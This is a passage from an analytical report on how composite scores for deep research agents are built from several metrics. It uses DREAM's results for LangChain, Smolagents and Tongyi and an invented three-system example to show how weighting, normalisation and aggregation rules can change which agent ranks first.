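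LangChain's agent also scored 85.08 for domain authoritativeness, so it mostly attached reputable sources to claims they did not support. This is arguably worse for a reader than no citation, because the report looks well sourced. The agent's factuality score, 44.64, was the lowest of the three, compared with 55.09 for Tongyi and 58.15 for Smolagents. The other two may have scored low on attribution partly because their developers tested them on short-answer questions, where citations earn no points.

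More recent open-source agents vary just as widely. Hirsch and colleagues tested the three that ranked highest on DeepResearch Bench in May 2026, using 20 of its tasks. They measured citation recall, the percentage of sentences needing a citation that cite sources supporting them. This corresponds roughly to the last column of the table. Nvidia's AI-Q scored 58.7 per cent, MS-Agent 28.5 and TrajectoryKit 7.1.

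They also traced each error back through the agent's sub-agents. About 31 per cent of AI-Q's errors were statements unsupported by the material it had collected, and the rest were citation faults, such as a missing link. MS-Agent sometimes cited the number of an internal note instead of a web page. TrajectoryKit, which runs on a much smaller model, often attached an invented statistic to a real source, yet its RACE score was close to MS-Agent's.

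RACE cannot easily detect such faults, because it cleans up citation formatting before the judge reads the report and never opens the links. Hirsch and colleagues saw this again when they told AI-Q not to use information without a citation. On 50 tasks, citation recall rose from 64.5 to 69.6 per cent, while the RACE score stayed at 52.6. The size of the improvement is uncertain because the standard errors are 3 to 4 points.

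### Reports without citations

If a report cites nothing, its attribution is zero, but its faithfulness is undefined because the formula divides zero correct citations by zero citations checked. Benchmarks handle this differently. FACT assigns the task an accuracy of zero, since the agent has given the reader no supported information. Tongyi Deep Research produced no citations on DeepResearch Bench or ResearchRubrics, and Ben Avraham and colleagues mark its faithfulness on both as "N/A" in a chart but list 0.00 for citation integrity and domain authoritativeness in their results table.

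Giving a report without sources zero for domain authoritativeness is hard to justify. Even the worst website earns 10 out of 100, so such a report ranks below one that relies entirely on social media. Smolagents scored 9.44 on DeepResearch Bench, which is possible only if some of its reports counted as zeros, so its score reflects how rarely it cited anything at least as much as the quality of its sources. On ResearchRubrics, it has 0.00 for authoritativeness but 2.03 for citation integrity. Under the published formulas, both cannot be right, because a positive integrity score requires at least one cited page, and that page would also raise authoritativeness above zero.

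Leaving out reports without valid citations can rank a model that rarely cites sources above one that always does. In the results of Onweller and colleagues, an open-source model called Pixtral Large produced valid citations for only 16.7 per cent of the questions. In those answers, the cited pages supported 51.4 per cent of the claims, compared with 47.7 per cent for GPT-5.4, which produced citations for every question. If questions without valid citations counted as zero, Pixtral Large would score about 9 per cent.

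When a report cites nothing, the fairest solution is probably to give it zero for attribution, mark faithfulness and authoritativeness as not applicable, and state how many reports had citations. That works when the metrics are listed separately, but a composite score needs a number for each one. If it includes both citation integrity and domain authoritativeness, and sets both to zero, it penalizes an agent twice for citing nothing.

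## How is a composite score built?

The designer of a composite score has to choose the metrics, rescale them, weight them, combine them, and decide whether to give equal weight to each task or to each dataset. Any of these choices can change which system comes first. The following invented example has three systems and three metrics, all scored as percentages where higher is better.

| System | Writing | Coverage | Citations |
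|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60 | 90 | 10 |
| B | 62 | 60 | 35 |
| C | 66 | 70 | 20 |

With a plain average, A wins with 53.3, ahead of B with 52.3 and C with 52.0.

### Choosing the metrics

A composite score counts a quality twice if two of its metrics measure much the same thing. If the example had a second citation metric with the same scores as the first, B would win with 48.0 and A would come last with 42.5.

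DREAM has six metrics. Three measure writing, coverage and reasoning, and the other three concern sources (factuality, citation integrity and domain authoritativeness). Ben Avraham and colleagues mention a composite score that averages all the metrics, but their results table lists only the separate scores. An equal average would give sources half the weight.

One remedy is to average related metrics first and then average the groups, which would reduce sources' share of the score to a quarter. *The Benchmark Lottery* (Dehghani, Tay and colleagues, 2021) discusses this option for VTAB, a benchmark of 19 image tasks, two of which use the same pictures.

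Missing scores also change the weights. *Balance of Benchmarks* (2026) analyses this effect in comparisons of AI models. If system A had no citation score and the composite averaged the other two metrics, A's composite score would rise from 53.3 to 75.0. An agent that cites nothing could therefore benefit if testers mark its citation metrics as not applicable.

### Putting the metrics on one scale

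Some metrics are counts instead of percentages, and others, such as error rates, are better when lower. Normalisation puts them all on one scale. The table shows the example's composite scores under five normalisation methods, each averaging the three metrics with equal weights. In the formulas, x is a system's score on one metric. The reference is an older system that scored 60 for writing, 60 for coverage and 10 for citations.

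| Method | Formula for each metric | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw percentages | x | **53.3** | 52.3 | 52.0 |
| Minimum to maximum | 100 × (x − lowest) ÷ (highest − lowest) | 33.3 | 44.4 | **57.8** |
| Standard scores | (x − mean) ÷ standard deviation | −0.29 | −0.01 | **0.30** |
| Ranks | Position among the systems (1 is best) | 2.33 | 2.00 | **1.67** |
| Relative to a reference | x ÷ reference's score | 1.17 | **1.84** | 1.42 |

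A leads on raw percentages because of how widely the scores spread. The writing scores differ by at most 6 points, which is worth 2 points in the average. The coverage scores differ by up to 30 points, worth 10 in the average, so A can come last on both other metrics and still win. A common range of 0 to 100 therefore does not give metrics equal influence, even when they have equal weights. If the metrics are uncorrelated, a rough formula for their actual influence is:

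Influence = weight × standard deviation ÷ sum of (weight × standard deviation) over all metrics

In the example, the standard deviations are 2.5 for writing, 12.5 for coverage and 10.3 for citations, so although each has a stated weight of a third, their actual influence is about 10, 49 and 41 per cent respectively.

*Ratings and rankings* (2011), a study of composite indicators, found that stated weights hardly ever match each variable's actual importance. Because the variables are correlated, often no set of weights can produce the intended importance. The stated weights do determine how much a gain on one variable offsets a loss on another. With equal weights, one extra point for coverage makes up for one point lost on citations.

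A wide spread in scores can be legitimate. If systems really do differ more in coverage than in writing, there is a case for letting coverage largely determine the ranking. But the designer should choose this deliberately rather than let it result from the scale the judge happens to use.

The minimum-to-maximum method depends on where the two limits come from. BIG-bench, a large collection of tasks for language models, uses this method with a lower and an upper limit for each task. The lower limit can be the score from random guessing, as Longjohn, Gopalan and Casleton (2024) explain in *Statistical Uncertainty Quantification for Aggregate Performance Metrics in Machine Learning Benchmarks*. Fixed limits stay the same when new systems are added. With limits of 0 and 100, the method leaves percentages unchanged.

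*TML-bench* (Pinchuk, 2026) compares data science agents on tasks with different units, and uses the best and worst results among the tested models as the limits. A system's score then depends on which other systems are tested. Suppose a system D joins the example with 30 for writing, 65 for coverage and 15 for citations. D comes last, but its low writing score widens the range for that metric from 6 points to 36, so C's lead in writing counts for much less. B now scores 63.0, A 61.1 and C 57.8, which moves C from first place to third even though the results of A, B and C on each metric are the same as before.

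Ranks avoid the problem of units. Halady, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Quo Vadis, Visual In-Context Learning?*, tested six vision models on 12 tasks, using measures as different as error in estimated depth and overlap between image regions. They ranked the models on each task and averaged the ranks. A simple baseline that copies an image from the example given to the model ranked ahead of one of the six.

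But ranks don't show how far apart the systems are or whether any of them was good. None of the six models could rotate an image by 90 degrees, yet one of them gets the best rank for that task, and that rank counts as much as first place on a task the models can do.

Scores relative to a reference are easy to explain, but a low reference score on a metric inflates every agent's relative score on it. B wins under this method because its citation score is 3.5 times the reference's 10. If the reference had scored 50 on every metric, the order would be the same as for raw percentages. Dehghani and colleagues describe a well-known case from Atari games, where researchers express an agent's score relative to a human player's. In a few games, such as Atlantis, agents score orders of magnitude higher than people. These games dominate the mean, so many researchers now report the median. RACE's formula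 limits the effect because no score can exceed 100.

### Setting the weights

A weighted average multiplies each normalised score by its weight and adds up the results:

Composite = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + w₃x₃, where the weights sum to 1

Equal weights are the most common choice, often because there is no clear basis for choosing others. *Assessing the Business Process Modeling Competences of Large Language Models* (2026) uses them, arguing that no evidence supports weighting any metric more heavily, and treats the resulting score only as a descriptive summary. *The Token Efficiency Index* (2026) uses equal weights to check more elaborate methods, whose complexity is hard to justify if they produce almost the same ranking.

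Weights can also come from the data. *Benchmark Health Index* (2026) gives more weight to metrics whose values are more spread out after min-max rescaling. In the example, the three rescaled metrics have almost the same spread, so the weights would stay close to a third each and C would still lead.

*Federated Timeline Synthesis* (2025), a paper on private model training, instead gives more weight to metrics with less statistical uncertainty:

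Weight = (1 ÷ variance of the metric) ÷ sum of (1 ÷ variance) over all metrics

Suppose every score in the example has a standard error of 2 points. After rescaling, this becomes 33 points for writing, 7 for coverage and 8 for citations. The error for writing is so large because the original writing scores ranged over only 6 points. The weights are then about 2 per cent for writing, 58 for coverage and 40 for citations. A wins with 57.7, B is second with 40.8, and C falls from first place to last with 37.5. C's lead under equal weights therefore rested largely on a difference in writing that could be noise. The drawback of this method is that a trivial metric that testers can measure exactly, such as the number of headings, would get a very large weight.

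Another method, called benefit of the doubt, gives each system the weights that favour it most, as long as no system would score above 1 with those weights. *The Token Efficiency Index* uses it to avoid imposing one set of priorities on organisations. In the example, all the weight can go on coverage for A, citations for B and writing for C, so all three score 1. This shows that each system is the best choice for somebody, but it doesn't rank them.

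### Combining the metrics

The rules in this table all start from the raw percentages.

| Rule | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean: (writing + coverage + citations) ÷ 3 | **53.3** | 52.3 | 52.0 |
| Geometric mean: cube root of (writing × coverage × citations) | 37.8 | **50.7** | 45.2 |
| Product with a penalty: average of writing and coverage × citations ÷ 100 | 7.5 | **21.4** | 13.6 |
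| Product with a bonus: average of writing and coverage × (1 + 0.2 × citations ÷ 100) | **76.5** | 65.3 | 70.7 |
| Pass mark of 15 for citations, then arithmetic mean | Fails | **52.3** | 52.0 |

With an arithmetic mean, a high score on one metric can offset a low score on another. A system with scores of 100, 100 and 0 averages 66.7 and beats one that scores 60 on everything. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) proves that such a case exists for any set of positive weights. In the proof, one system scores zero on a critical metric and gets full marks on the rest. It beats any rival whose scores are all equal and below the first system's average.

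The geometric mean makes it much harder for a high score on one measure to make up for a low score on another. With different weights, the formula is x₁^w₁ × x₂^w₂ × ..., where each x is a score and each w is its weight. If the weights are equal, doubling citations from 10 to 20 helps as much as doubling coverage from 45 to 90. When scores are divided by those of a reference system, the choice of reference doesn't affect the ranking, because it changes every system's geometric mean by the same factor.

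A single zero reduces the geometric mean to zero. *QuantumNovelty* (2026), which describes an agent that reviews physics papers, uses the geometric mean so that a result with one part missing scores badly however good the rest is. But the mean is very sensitive to small changes near zero. A rise in the citation score from 1 to 2 per cent, which could easily be chance, raises a three-metric composite by 26 per cent. Systems with a zero on any metric also all tie, even if one of them is far better on everything else.

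*DR. BENCH* uses a product. *DR. BENCH* (2025) is a set of 214 research tasks with criteria, keywords and trustworthy web pages chosen by experts. The score for each task is:

Integrated score = 100 × quality × (1 − drift) × source boost

A report can earn up to 30 points on criteria for its specific task and up to 73 points on general criteria for reports. Quality is the average of the two scores, each taken as a fraction of its maximum.

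Drift measures whether the report stays on topic, using five keywords that it should contain and five that suggest it has strayed. For each keyword, the benchmark divides the number of appearances by an expected number, with a maximum of 1, and multiplies the result by a judge's relevance rating, also rescaled to a maximum of 1. It then averages these values over each set of five:

Drift = 0.7 × (1 − average for the wanted keywords) + 0.3 × average for the unwanted keywords

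The boost rewards citations of the pages that the experts chose, and to a lesser extent citations of other pages on the same websites:

Source boost = 1 + 0.2 × (0.7 × share of the chosen pages cited + 0.3 × share of citations from the same websites)

The composite score can reach 120, but the best of the 13 systems tested, Alibaba's Qwen agent, averaged 34.6. Kimi-K2 had the highest quality score, 0.671 against Qwen's 0.635, but came fourth overall because its reports strayed more from the wanted keywords. The keyword lists are crude for a factor that affects the ranking this much. For a question on electric vehicles, "fuel cars" is an unwanted term, so a report can lose points for sensibly comparing the two.

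A component's spread also matters when scores are multiplied, but in proportional terms. The best quality score was 68 per cent above the worst, while the best score for staying on topic was 17 per cent above the worst. The source boost raised scores by only 0.3 to 3.8 per cent, and GPT-5 had the highest boost but still came eighth. As in the invented example, a system that cites badly loses little when sources count as a bonus, but can come last when they count as a penalty.

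When a composite score is a product, the order of multiplying and averaging also matters. *DR. BENCH* calculates the score for each task and then averages the results. Multiplying Qwen's average quality, focus and boost instead gives 34.3, not the published 34.6. An arithmetic mean with fixed weights gives the same result in either order if no scores are missing.

A pass mark is the strictest option. *Which reported inputs govern molecular docking reproducibility?* (2026), a study of computational chemistry, applies one to scientific evidence, where R is a source's relevance and Q its quality, both from 0 to 1:

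Score = 100 × R × Q if R reaches the pass mark, otherwise 0

Adding relevance (R) and quality (Q) would give credit to an excellent source on the wrong subject. A geometric mean would not, but the study uses a pass mark for relevance because readers can more easily see what it excludes. The disadvantage is that scores drop suddenly below the pass mark. If the pass mark is 0.5, a source with a quality of 0.8 scores 40 when its relevance is 0.50 and 0 when its relevance is 0.49.

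*HiEviDR-Bench* (2026) requires deep research reports to pass a series of thresholds in order. Even a correct conclusion earns points only if the report has supported all the claims on which that conclusion depends.

The strictness of a composite score can change the size of a lead even when the ranking stays the same. *Evaluating Deep Research Agents on Expert Consulting Work* (2026) reports a strict and a relaxed composite for three systems. OpenAI's agent scored about 61 on both. Claude Opus 4.6, which scored zero on at least one criterion in 29 of its 70 attempts, received 38.5 on the strict composite and 50.2 on the relaxed one. OpenAI's lead over Claude was therefore about 23 points on the strict composite and 11 on the relaxed one.

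### Counting tasks or datasets equally

When tasks come from several datasets, there are two ways to average them:

Equal tasks = sum of (number of tasks × dataset average) ÷ total number of tasks

Equal datasets = sum of dataset averages ÷ number of datasets

Suppose the example's scores come from one dataset with 100 tasks and another with 20. A's plain average is 56 on the first and 40 on the second, B's is 52 and 54, and C's is 52 on both. If every task has equal weight, A leads with 53.3, as before. If both datasets have equal weight, B leads with 53.0, C scores 52.0 and A drops to 48.0.

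Weighting every task equally makes sense if all the tasks sample the same kind of work, since each task then adds the same amount of information. If each dataset represents a different use, it makes more sense to weight the datasets equally, because the number of tasks in a dataset mostly reflects how many its creators had the resources to write.

DREAM's published averages use raw percentages. For five of the six metrics, they match the averages obtained by weighting every task equally, which gives ResearchRubrics 44 per cent of the weight, LiveResearchBench 35 per cent and DeepResearch Bench 22 per cent. The averages for the sixth metric, domain authoritativeness, fit only if ResearchRubrics counts as 5 tasks instead of 101, perhaps because most reports for that benchmark had no score on this metric. Counting all 101 tasks would lower the domain authoritativeness average for Smolagents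 Open Deep Research from 17.96 to 10.50.

### The case against mean scores

In 2021, Dehghani and colleagues criticised the use of averages in machine learning benchmarks, arguing that a method often looks superior because a benchmark happens to suit it. They took the scores of 55 models on SuperGLUE, a benchmark of eight language tasks, and averaged them over every set of four tasks. Six different models came first across the 70 sets. They also noted that averaging favours all-round models over specialists, although a user may need only the specialist's one skill.

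*What are the best systems?* (Colombo, Noiry and colleagues, 2022) shows how a task's scale can affect a total score. In its example, three systems have error scores on six tasks, so lower is better. The first system has the lowest total (16.72, against 19.61 and 20.23), mainly because of the third task, which has by far the largest scores (10, 13 and 15). Adding up ranks instead gives totals of 13, 12 and 11, which reverses the order.

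Colombo and colleagues propose ranking the systems on each task, then finding the overall order that disagrees least with those rankings. Adding up each system's ranks gives a quick approximation. They tested this approach in a simulation with 20 systems and 20 tasks, reversing the true order on some tasks. Reversing two to five tasks was enough to ruin the ranking by mean score, while a method based on ranks withstood about ten reversals. However, the gaps between systems were at least as large in the reversed tasks as in the others, which put the mean at a disadvantage.

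Neither the mean nor the sum of ranks shows whether a lead is larger than chance would produce. Longjohn and colleagues examined this for the models on VTAB's leaderboard, using simulated answers that matched each model's published accuracy. The top two models averaged 68.0 and 67.6 per cent. After minimum-to-maximum rescaling, their scores were 88.4 and 89.5, which reversed their order. But when the team compared the two models directly and allowed for chance, neither method established a difference between them. The choice of scoring rule mattered more for the model Rotation, which had the sixth-highest average accuracy, 60.4 per cent, but the third-best average rank among the top six.

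### The case for a composite

Anyone who has to pick one system must weigh the metrics against each other, even without a composite score. In the example, choosing A over B means giving up 25 points on citations to gain 30 on coverage. A composite with published weights makes that judgement visible, so others can dispute it or substitute their own. If the designer fixes the weights before seeing the results, developers also have a harder time advertising whichever metric favours their system.

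A single number also makes it easier to track progress over the years, as long as the tasks, judge and formula stay the same. Despite their criticism, Dehghani and colleagues credit shared benchmarks with a large role in advancing machine learning.

The statistical argument is that averaging reduces noise. Longjohn and colleagues give the formula for the uncertainty of a weighted average:

Variance of composite = sum of (weight² × variance of each metric) + 2 × sum of (weight × weight × covariance) over all pairs of metrics

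If the three metrics in the example each have a standard error of 2 points and their errors are independent, the standard error of the plain average is 1.2 points. It rises to 1.6 if the errors have a correlation of 0.5. Correlated errors are likely when the same judge grades every metric, because a judge that scores a report's writing too high may also score its coverage too high.

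## Can the same results produce different winners?

They can, and DREAM's results are an example. Ben Avraham and colleagues publish six averages over all datasets for each of the three open-source agents.

| Metric | LangChain | Smolagents | Tongyi | Smolagents minus LangChain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writing quality | 62.17 | 63.97 | 61.72 | +1.80 |
| Factuality | 44.64 | 58.15 | 55.09 | +13.51 |
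| Citation integrity | 15.92 | 4.78 | 1.03 | −11.14 |
| Domain authoritativeness | 85.08 | 17.96 | 3.38 | −67.12 |
| Key-information coverage | 65.96 | 75.95 | 57.95 | +9.99 |
| Reasoning quality | 57.28 | 69.16 | 45.48 | +11.88 |

The paper says that Smolagents leads on most metrics except citation integrity. Smolagents does lead on four metrics, but LangChain also leads on domain authoritativeness, by the widest margin in the table. The paper also credits Smolagents with the best source quality, although Smolagents is far behind on two of the three source metrics.

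The composite scores below were calculated from these averages for this report, and DREAM does not report them. The averages come from the February 2026 version of the paper, which appeared in the ACL conference proceedings that July.

| Rule | LangChain | Smolagents | Tongyi |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain mean | **55.2** | 48.3 | 37.4 |
| Geometric mean | **49.2** | 34.5 | 17.7 |
| Median | 59.7 | **61.1** | 50.3 |
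| Minimum to maximum, then mean | 52.4 | **73.8** | 12.9 |
| Mean of standard scores | 0.14 | **0.66** | −0.80 |
| Mean rank (1 is best) | 1.83 | **1.33** | 2.83 |
| Plain mean without domain authoritativeness | 49.2 | **54.4** | 44.3 |
| Mean of the four groups of criteria | 58.5 | **59.0** | 46.2 |

Tongyi comes last under every rule. It scores below Smolagents on all six metrics, so no set of weights can put it ahead. It beats LangChain only on factuality. If the other five metrics split the remaining weight equally, factuality would need about 69 per cent of the total to move Tongyi into second place.

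First place is less certain. Smolagents scores better than LangChain on four metrics, so LangChain can win only if citation integrity and domain authoritativeness have enough weight in the composite score.

### One metric decides the plain mean

LangChain leads by 6.8 points on the plain mean of the six metrics. Domain authoritativeness adds 11.2 points to that lead, and the other five metrics together reduce it by 4.3.

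*FinTrace* (2026), a benchmark of how language models use tools in financial tasks, checks whether its ranking depends on any single metric. It removes one metric at a time, recalculates the mean and ranks the models again. In the same test on DREAM's averages, LangChain stays ahead by 6.0 to 10.9 points unless the removed metric is domain authoritativeness, in which case Smolagents leads by 5.2 points.

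Domain authoritativeness does not need much weight to have this effect. If w is its weight and the other five metrics share the rest equally, the two agents tie when:

w × 67.12 = (1 − w) × 5.21

LangChain leads whenever domain authoritativeness has more than about 7 per cent of the weight (w = 0.072). In a plain mean of six metrics, domain authoritativeness has 16.7 per cent.

*Ratings and rankings* gives the example of a university dean who weights publications, teaching and administrative work equally. If publication scores have a variance of 7, the other two each have a variance of 1, and the three are uncorrelated, publications account for 78 per cent of the variation in the total. Staff who publish little can then hardly make up for it through teaching or administrative work, despite the equal weights. Score ranges also differ widely in DREAM's table, where domain authoritativeness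 spans 82 points and writing quality little more than 2.

A designer could defend giving source reputation a weight of more than 7 per cent. Someone who wants a reading list on an unfamiliar subject might value LangChain's links to government agencies and universities even if the report describes those pages badly. The plain mean gives this reader a reasonable answer.

A reputable website is of little use to someone relying on the report if the cited page doesn't support the claim. One way to account for this is to multiply domain authoritativeness by citation integrity, so that reputation counts only to the extent that the citations support the claims. The product is 13.5 for LangChain and 0.9 for Smolagents. If it replaces the two separate scores, Smolagents has the higher mean, 53.6 to LangChain's 48.7.

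LangChain's citation integrity score would not be enough on its own to give it the highest unweighted mean. If domain authoritativeness were left out and the other four metrics shared the remaining weight equally, citation integrity would need more than 45 per cent of the weight to put LangChain first.

### Why the geometric mean agrees

The geometric mean depends on the ratios between scores, not the differences. On the four metrics where Smolagents leads, its scores are 1.03 to 1.30 times LangChain's. LangChain scores 3.3 times as high as Smolagents on citation integrity and 4.7 times as high on domain authoritativeness. These two ratios outweigh the other four, so LangChain has the higher geometric mean.

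Unlike the plain mean, this rule still puts LangChain first when domain authoritativeness is missing, by 44.1 to 39.3. The citation integrity score of 4.78 is so close to zero that it is enough to decide the order.

This rule suits an organisation that needs every quality to some degree, such as a newspaper that cannot print unsourced claims. But it only compares the agents with each other, and such an organisation would probably reject all three, since even a pass mark of 20 for citation integrity would exclude them.

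*The Token Efficiency Index* suggests comparing the rankings produced by the arithmetic and geometric means. It argues that if the rankings are similar, the choice of rule matters little in practice, and if they differ, some system's strong metrics are probably offsetting a weak one. In DREAM's table, the two means agree on all three places, but the other six rules produce a different winner. Agreement between the two means is therefore weak evidence that a ranking would hold under other rules. Domain authoritativeness contributes heavily to LangChain's lead under both means.

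The result also depends on whether the scores are rescaled first. *The Token Efficiency Index* applies min-max scaling before it takes the geometric mean, and replaces the resulting zeros with one billionth. LangChain has the lowest factuality score of the three, so its rescaled score on that metric is zero. Smolagents then scores 59.6 out of 100 and LangChain 1.9. If the replacement value were one hundredth, LangChain would score 27.6. Smolagents would still win, but the size of its lead depends heavily on the replacement value, which isn't based on the reports.

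### Why rescaling and ranks favour Smolagents

After min-max scaling, Smolagents scores 100 on four metrics, 25 on citation integrity and 18 on domain authoritativeness. LangChain scores 100 on the two citation metrics, but 0 on factuality and between 20 and 50 on the rest.

The method gives one point of writing quality as much weight as 36 points of domain authoritativeness. This is hard to justify when the three agents write about equally well, but Smolagents still leads by 68.6 to 58.9 when writing quality is excluded. Standard scores produce the same winner, largely because they also remove the differences in spread between metrics.

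Rescaling is reasonable for someone who has to choose one of these three agents and wants one near the best available on each metric. It is less suitable for deciding whether an agent is good enough. Smolagents' composite of 73.8 is the highest in the table of rules, although the agent gives hardly any sources for its claims.

The median hides this weakness completely. With six metrics, it is the average of the third and fourth highest scores, which for Smolagents are writing quality and factuality. If both of its citation scores fell to zero, the median would still be 61.1. The median measures typical performance, so it is unsuitable for anyone who would reject an agent over a single serious fault.

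When agents are scored by rank, Smolagents' 1.8-point lead in writing counts as much as LangChain's 67-point lead in domain authoritativeness. Halady and colleagues, who used average ranks for vision models, warn that such rankings lose nuance when read in isolation.

Still, there is good reason to distrust the size of the gaps. *Vote'n'Rank* (2022), which applies voting rules to benchmarks, points out that averaging metrics assumes they are all of the same kind. DREAM's six metrics all run from 0 to 100, but they differ in kind. Coverage is a share of essential facts, while domain authoritativeness is an average of website ratings, so ten points on one have no natural equivalent on the other.

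Agents can also be ranked by vote, without averaging their scores. Each metric counts as one vote, and one agent ranks above another if it scores higher on more metrics. Smolagents beats LangChain by four votes to two and Tongyi by six to none, while LangChain beats Tongyi by five to one. When Ben Avraham and colleagues call Smolagents the leader on most metrics, they are in effect using this rule. The composite they announce is an average, which would have put LangChain first.

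Votes can also have weights. *Beyond Arrow* (2026), a study of majority voting in benchmarks, suggests counting a more important metric's ranking several times. Counting both citation metrics twice would tie the vote at four each, and counting them three times would give LangChain a six-to-four win. If only domain authoritativeness received extra weight, it would need more than 37.5 per cent of the total for LangChain to win, compared with 7 per cent under the weighted mean. Voting therefore suits readers who consider all six metrics relevant but have little confidence in their scales.

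With three or more systems, majority votes can produce a cycle in which A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A, leaving no winner. *Beyond Arrow* examines conditions under which such cycles cannot occur. They do not occur with DREAM's averages.

### A lead of half a point

If the four groups in DREAM's taxonomy have equal weight, the three source metrics together make up a quarter of the composite, and Smolagents leads by 59.0 to 58.5.

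Under this rule, domain authoritativeness has 8.3 per cent of the weight. A weight of 7 per cent would be enough for LangChain to win if the other five metrics counted equally, but here writing, coverage and reasoning count for 25 per cent each, and Smolagents leads on all three. The rule is a natural choice for someone who accepts the taxonomy as a list of what makes a good report, but Smolagents' overall lead is so small that it depends on how the table's averages were calculated.

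Outside domain authoritativeness, giving every task equal weight reproduces 14 of the 15 published averages to within 0.02 points. The exception is Smolagents' writing quality, which should be 64.19 instead of 63.97. Correcting it doesn't change any of the winners.

For domain authoritativeness, ResearchRubrics seems to count as only 5 tasks rather than 101. Missing scores for reports without citations could explain this for Smolagents and Tongyi, but not for LangChain, which regularly cited sources on that dataset. Perhaps the team rated the websites for only five tasks. That would also explain why Smolagents scored exactly zero for domain authoritativeness but slightly above zero for citation integrity, if those five reports contained no citations and some of the other 96 did.

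If ResearchRubrics is given its full weight of 101 tasks, the domain authoritativeness averages become 87.1 for LangChain, 10.5 for Smolagents and 2.0 for Tongyi. LangChain's lead on the plain mean grows from 6.8 to 8.4 points, and the threshold for domain authoritativeness falls from 7.2 to 6.4 per cent. With equal weight for the four groups, LangChain now wins by 58.7 to 58.4. Neither version is clearly better, because the published averages give ResearchRubrics far less weight than it has on the other metrics, while the full weight may treat five reports as representative of 101.

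The zeros that DREAM appears to give reports without citations matter even more. Smolagents would win the plain mean if its domain authoritativeness score were above 59.0 and LangChain's stayed the same. That corresponds to an average rating of about 6 out of 10, the top of DREAM's range for ordinary commercial websites. If the metric covered only reports with citations, Smolagents might well reach that level, but its score would then come from a small and possibly unrepresentative subset of its reports.

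### Rankings that hold up better

Rankings on other benchmarks are often less sensitive to how scores are combined. *FinTrace* recalculated its overall score as the median of its nine metrics instead of their mean. The rank correlation between the two versions was 0.974, meaning that only one of the 78 pairs among the 13 models changed order. The top three and top five each contained the same models as before.

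*Evaluating Deep Research Agents on Expert Consulting Work* tried four alternatives to its equal weighting of automatic checks and graded criteria. Under all four, OpenAI's system stayed first, Google's second and Anthropic's third, and every system's average changed by less than 1.5 points.

*DRBench Pro* (2026), a benchmark for professional research tasks, varied the settings of its breadth and depth metrics and re-ranked 16 agents. Lowering one setting reversed the depth order of 5 of the 120 pairs of agents, but only two of those pairs differed by more than half a point both before and after the change. Requiring a gap of that size both times is a useful way to separate real reversals from near-ties. In DREAM's table, the reversal caused by removing domain authoritativeness would count as real, with leads of 6.8 and 5.2 points, but the one under the four-group rule would not, because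 LangChain leads by only 0.3 points after the recalculation.

The test in *DRBench Pro*, however, only adjusts how each metric works, which is a milder change than removing a whole metric. *MMDeepResearch-Bench* (2026), which tests deep research with both text and images, removed each of the three components of its score in turn. The rank correlations with the full ranking were 0.94, 0.83 and 0.77, where 1 means an identical order. These figures are approximate because the calculation combined scores from separate runs, but they suggest that the choice of components can affect the ranking of deep research agents other than the three in DREAM.

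A composite ranking is likely to be stable when systems that do well on one metric also do well on the others. LangChain and Smolagents have nearly opposite strengths, so which one ranks higher depends on how the scoring rule weights those strengths.

Some of the disagreement between rules may also come from a badly measured metric. *Measurement Risk in Supervised Financial NLP* (2026) found this in a test of how language models classify financial text, where one of the five metrics had reached its ceiling and another depended almost entirely on two samples. Without these two, all three rules for combining rankings produced the same order, and the measured sensitivity to the choice of metric fell by about a third.

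Domain authoritativeness is a similar case because it gives zeros to reports without citations and apparently uses five tasks from ResearchRubrics. Without it, Smolagents wins under every rule in the table except the geometric mean. The geometric mean differs because of citation integrity, where LangChain's 15.9 is more than three times Smolagents' 4.8 but only 11 points higher on a scale of 100.

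## Does a ranking carry over from one dataset to another?

DREAM's three agents keep the same overall order across datasets, but the gaps between them change considerably. The table lists the scores that Ben Avraham and colleagues published for each dataset. They did not publish the last column, which is the plain mean of the six metrics.

| Dataset | Agent | Writing | Factuality | Citation integrity | Domain authoritativeness | Coverage | Reasoning | Plain mean |
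|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepResearch Bench | LangChain | 63.69 | 46.02 | 14.43 | 86.32 | 64.99 | 53.34 | **54.8** |
| | Smolagents | 63.30 | 57.64 | 2.45 | 9.44 | 74.15 | 63.68 | 45.1 |
| | Tongyi | 63.95 | 58.58 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 58.53 | 40.56 | 36.9 |
| LiveResearchBench | LangChain | 60.75 | 38.11 | 11.90 | 84.00 | 63.66 | 59.04 | **52.9** |
| | Smolagents | 61.71 | 56.90 | 9.67 | 24.41 | 73.55 | 68.82 | 49.2 |
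| | Tongyi | 60.03 | 51.69 | 2.92 | 5.71 | 55.17 | 46.95 | 37.1 |
| ResearchRubrics | LangChain | 62.53 | 49.13 | 19.81 | 90.00 | 68.25 | 57.84 | **57.9** |
| | Smolagents | 66.60 | 59.38 | 2.03 | 0.00 | 78.74 | 72.15 | 46.5 |
| | Tongyi | 61.92 | 56.06 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 59.87 | 46.75 | 37.4 |

LangChain ranks first, Smolagents second and Tongyi last on every dataset. LangChain leads Smolagents by 9.7 points on DeepResearch Bench, 3.7 on LiveResearchBench and 11.4 on ResearchRubrics. Without domain authoritativeness, Smolagents leads LangChain on every dataset, by 3.8, 7.4 and 4.3 points respectively, and Tongyi remains last. The winner here therefore depends on the choice of metrics but not on the dataset. This is an easy test, though, because it involves only three agents, whose plain means are always at least 3.7 points apart.

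The two citation metrics account for about three quarters of the drop in LangChain's lead between DeepResearch Bench and LiveResearchBench. Smolagents scored higher on both metrics on LiveResearchBench than on either of the other datasets, and Tongyi cited sources only on LiveResearchBench. Something in that dataset's tasks, perhaps the more precise instructions about format, probably prompts agents to cite sources.

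The 11.4-point lead on ResearchRubrics is less certain because the domain authoritativeness scores for that dataset seem to come from only five tasks. If each agent's domain authoritativeness score there matched its own score on DeepResearch Bench, the lead would be 9.3 points.

### Difficulty, gaps and order

A new dataset can raise or lower every system's score without changing how the systems compare. All three agents scored 4.6 to 5.2 points higher for coverage on ResearchRubrics than on LiveResearchBench. The ResearchRubrics tasks may be easier, or the coverage questions may be, since DREAM writes new ones for every task. Either way, an agent tested only on ResearchRubrics would score about five points higher for coverage than an equally good one tested only on LiveResearchBench.

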